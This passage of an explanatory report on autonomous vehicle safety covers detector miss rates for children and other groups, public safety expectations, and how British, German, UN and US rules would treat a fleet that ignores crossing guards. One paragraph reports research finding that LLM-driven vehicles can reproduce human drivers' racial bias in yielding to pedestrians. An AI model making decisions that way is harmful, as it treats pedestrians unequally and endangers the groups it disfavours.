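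| | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight detectors | 24% | 44% |
| Average by day | 19% | 41% |
| Average at night | 38% | 63% |
| Faster R-CNN (one of the two most accurate) | 5% | 26% |
| PRNet (the least accurate) | 45% | 61% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. Greater accuracy didn't solve the problem. Faster R-CNN, which was more accurate than PRNet, missed children five times as often as adults, while PRNet missed them about 1.4 times as often. The night figures are less certain because they are based on about 70 children.

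The detectors showed little average difference by skin tone, missing 30.2% of light-skinned people and 29.7% of dark-skinned people. Three detectors had statistically significant differences, and all three missed light-skinned people more often, by 2 to 4 percentage points. At night, the detectors missed light-skinned people more often by an average of 3 points, but the difference wasn't significant, and the sample had only about 120 dark-skinned people. However, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which precision was 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in low light. The evidence of a disadvantage is therefore mixed for darker-skinned people but strong for children, at least for these detectors.

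The eight detectors missed women slightly more often than men at night (37% against 33%), and the difference was significant for six of them. During the day there was almost no difference.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, and looked at posture instead of age or skin tone. Their eight detectors tended to miss people who were seen from the side, had their legs together or had straight arms. The side view is worrying because people crossing the road usually appear side-on to an approaching car. Hiding the lower body, as parked cars often do, reduced detection more than hiding the head. Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate detector, missed 8% of people overall at a middling confidence setting, but its miss rate was nearly 10 percentage points higher when the right knee was hidden than when it was visible. People with a bent elbow,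 which can mean that they are gesturing, were easier to detect, so if a car ignores a hand signal, the cause is probably not a failure to detect the person.

These miss rates are far too high to describe a robotaxi, which takes many images a second and also has lidar and radar. But the extra images help less than they would if each miss were independent, because whatever makes a child hard to see in one image is usually still there in the next. If misses were independent, a detector that missed a child in 26% of images would miss her in ten images in a row less than once in 700,000 times.

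Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children largely because they look small. If so, the main effect may be that cars detect children later. A child 1.1 metres tall looks about as tall in the camera image at 38 metres as a 1.75-metre adult does at 60. At 25 mph, both distances leave plenty of room to stop. At 45 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 39 metres to stop, so it could avoid an adult detected at 60 metres but might hit a child detected at 38.

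Neither experiment tested human drivers, who also have trouble seeing children behind parked cars, so unequal detection doesn't show that automated cars make any group worse off than before. Waymo's crash count is somewhat reassuring about children. Even if all seven of its pedestrian injury crashes had involved children, that would be fewer than expected from human drivers, as long as children made up more than 8% of the pedestrians human drivers injure. Allowing for chance in the count of seven raises that threshold to about 15%. The record can't rule out a higher risk for smaller groups, such as wheelchair users.

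A car may also detect all pedestrians equally well but treat them differently. In the Portland experiment described earlier, human drivers were less likely to stop for Black pedestrians. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) reports that general-purpose AI models can reproduce this kind of bias when they make the driving decisions. This doesn't show that current robotaxis do, but any system that learns from human driving could also learn drivers' prejudices. A company could test for this by changing only the pedestrian's appearance in a simulation and checking whether the car still yields.

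### How much safer do people want the cars to be?

In surveys, people usually say that a self-driving car should be much safer than a human driver. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some respondents judged self-driving vehicles and others judged human-driven ones. The researchers modelled how acceptance fell as risk rose, and found that self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for the same share of people to accept them.

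ASIS's *Risks of the New Ride* translates this into about three to five deaths a year per 100,000 people, compared with a global rate of 17.4. It adds that Liu found the result surprising. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's, which would require a 99% reduction. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes it about 5.5 times as safe as human drivers by that measure, which would meet the less strict demand. The IIHS figure of 68% fewer police-reportable crashes makes it only about three times as safe, and nobody yet has enough data on deaths.

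Liu cautioned in *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?* that this was a single survey and "not conclusive". Later studies in China and South Korea also found a figure of four to five times, which makes the result more convincing. In those studies, people were less willing to accept a self-driving vehicle than a human-driven one even when the two were equally safe, because they trusted it less rather than because they had stronger negative feelings about it. But tiny probabilities are hard to judge in a questionnaire, and people's answers may poorly predict what they accept once the cars are on their street.

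Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, link these demands to two known biases. One is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software even when it performs better than people. The other is illusory superiority, the tendency to think oneself better than average. Someone who believes they crash half as often as the average driver will see a car that is 40% safer than average as less safe than their own driving.

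Most drivers can really be safer than average, because a small number of drunk or reckless drivers raise the average crash rate. By one of the earlier estimates, attentive drivers have about a third fewer crashes than average, so an attentive driver who wants a car at least a third safer than average only wants it to match their own driving.

It can be reasonable to react more harshly to unfamiliar errors. When a human driver misses a crossing guard in heavy rain, other drivers understand how it happened and can guess when it might happen again. If a self-driving car drives past a guard in plain view on a clear morning, nobody outside the company knows what else it might fail to recognise, and every car in the fleet may have the same fault. That is a good reason to think the car is more dangerous than it seemed, especially when it is new. This reason weakens as the fleet's record grows, and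 it can't justify treating an injury as worse because its cause was strange.

Recent British research suggests that people tend to judge driving by behaviour rather than crash rates. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation document, reports on six workshops in three places, where participants described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, not statistics. They gave moderate support to requiring the cars to match a "careful and competent" driver, and liked the standard more once they understood that it was higher than the average. In a survey by DG Cities, safety was not a priority for many respondents, though a standard above careful and competent could increase support significantly. If people judge a driver by behaviour, one video of a car ignoring a crossing guard may well affect their opinion more than statistics showing fewer crashes.

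### A crossing guard under British and German rules

Suppose a fleet has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and has never hit a child, but its cars drive past a crossing guard's raised stop sign in one encounter out of 200. If 1,000 cars each meet two guards on a school day, that is ten violations a day.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 would not let a company rely on a lower total alone. It requires the transport secretary to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that "careful and competent" is also the legal benchmark for human drivers.

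The draft principles cover the crossing guard in several ways. Vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, which require drivers to stop for a school crossing patrol showing its sign. They should also respond to instructions from "emergency services and other authorised officials", take particular care around children, and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. Respondents to an earlier government call for evidence also listed understanding hand signals as part of careful driving.

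The fleet would therefore have trouble meeting the British standard, but it wouldn't automatically fail. The transport secretary must have "particular regard" to the principles, which leaves room for judgement. The Act also counts a vehicle as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low. The company could argue that 1 in 200 is low enough, and that some human drivers ignore crossing guards too.

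The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out because it expects British fleets to be too small at first to produce statistically meaningful results. Instead it plans to assess behaviour, and examiners have already adapted the framework for human driving tests to automated vehicles. Such an assessment could miss a rare failure. An examiner who watched the fleet's cars meet ten crossing guards would have only a 5% chance of seeing a failure, and would need to watch about 600 encounters to have a 95% chance. The assessment would need simulation or data from cars already on the road to find the fault.

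These rules are not yet final. The consultation ran until September 9, 2026, and the government plans to put the principles before Parliament next year, according to BIBA (2026), which represents British insurance brokers.

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving published 20 rules in 2017. Under one of them, authorities should license automated systems only if they promise less harm than human driving, a condition the rule calls a "positive balance of risks". The fleet in the example would meet that condition, but the same rule treats it as a minimum and puts the protection of individuals ahead of calculations of overall benefit. Other rules call for defensive driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, and forbid those who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who have no part in them. That last rule concerns unavoidable accidents, so it doesn't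 settle the case of the crossing guard, but it reflects the same concern about people who never chose the risk.

The code is only advice, but Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires them to be able to obey traffic rules by themselves. In practice, the company would have to deal with the fault regardless of its crash total.

### The same case under UN and American rules

A UN forum approved the first international rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the rules require an automated driving system to match or exceed a competent human driver and to pose no unreasonable risk. The article said the regulation would take effect in about a month, but a treaty notice dated July 30 (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object. The regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth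 of them object, so it wasn't in force in early December.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* summarises a British proposal for explaining the regulation's requirement that a system have ways to detect and respond to instructions from "road safety agents". These instructions include orders to pull over, give way or move out of the way. The summary lists lights, sirens, audio messages and written signs as ways to give them, but not hand signals, so a crossing guard's stop sign would fit the list better than a wave. It doesn't specify whether a crossing guard counts as an agent.

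The negotiators have also disagreed about how much the car must do itself. The British proposal would let manufacturers rely on remote staff, or on the agent getting in and driving. Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, would make the system itself responsible for responding as well as detecting, and would remove the examples of remote help. The difference matters for a crossing guard, because children may already be stepping into the road while the car waits for remote staff to answer. Remote staff can also give the wrong answer, as one worker did about a school bus in Austin.

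Even a breach of this duty might not count as an unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs also records a proposal from SAE International to apply that label to a performance problem only after weighing its frequency and severity. Ten violations a day is frequent for a fleet of 1,000 cars, but the company would point out that nobody had been hurt. A regulator could answer that severity depends on what could happen, since the guard protects children in the road.

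The United States doesn't take part in the system under which countries approve vehicles to these UN regulations. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA asked for views on a parallel UN text and how it might relate to future American rules. Federal law doesn't currently require a company to prove that its automated driving is safer than human driving before putting the cars on the road. Companies certify that their vehicles meet existing standards, few of which concern how a vehicle drives itself. States can add their own conditions.

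Federal law requires a recall if a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. A federal appeals court held in 1975 that vehicles can be defective if more than a trivial number of them fail in ordinary use. The test applies to the particular fault, so a company can't offset it with crashes its cars avoided elsewhere.

Waymo recalled its software over a school bus fault despite its good injury record, and its cars stayed on the road while it worked on a fix. A fleet that ignored crossing guards would probably face the same response, especially after NHTSA described failures around emergency crews as a safety problem in the design in its July 2026 letter. Keeping the cars on the road preserves the lower total harm, while the recall puts pressure on the company to remove the fault. This seems better than either banning the cars or ignoring the problem. The drawback is that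 children remain exposed until a repair works, and the first one may fail, as it did with the school buses.

NHTSA is also rewriting its guidance for developers, which would remain voluntary. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the new version may include chapters on emergency responders, work zones and the behaviour a system should be capable of. The agency is taking comments until July 2027.

A recall also depends on somebody noticing the fault. School officials in Austin recorded the cars that passed their buses, but few crossing guards have a camera, and a car that drives past a guard without hitting anyone won't appear in a crash report. The company's own recordings would show the violation. The UN regulation would require manufacturers to store safety data and to monitor and report how their cars perform. This could help regulators find such a fault before a child is hurt, if the reporting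 rules cover violations that don't end in a crash.
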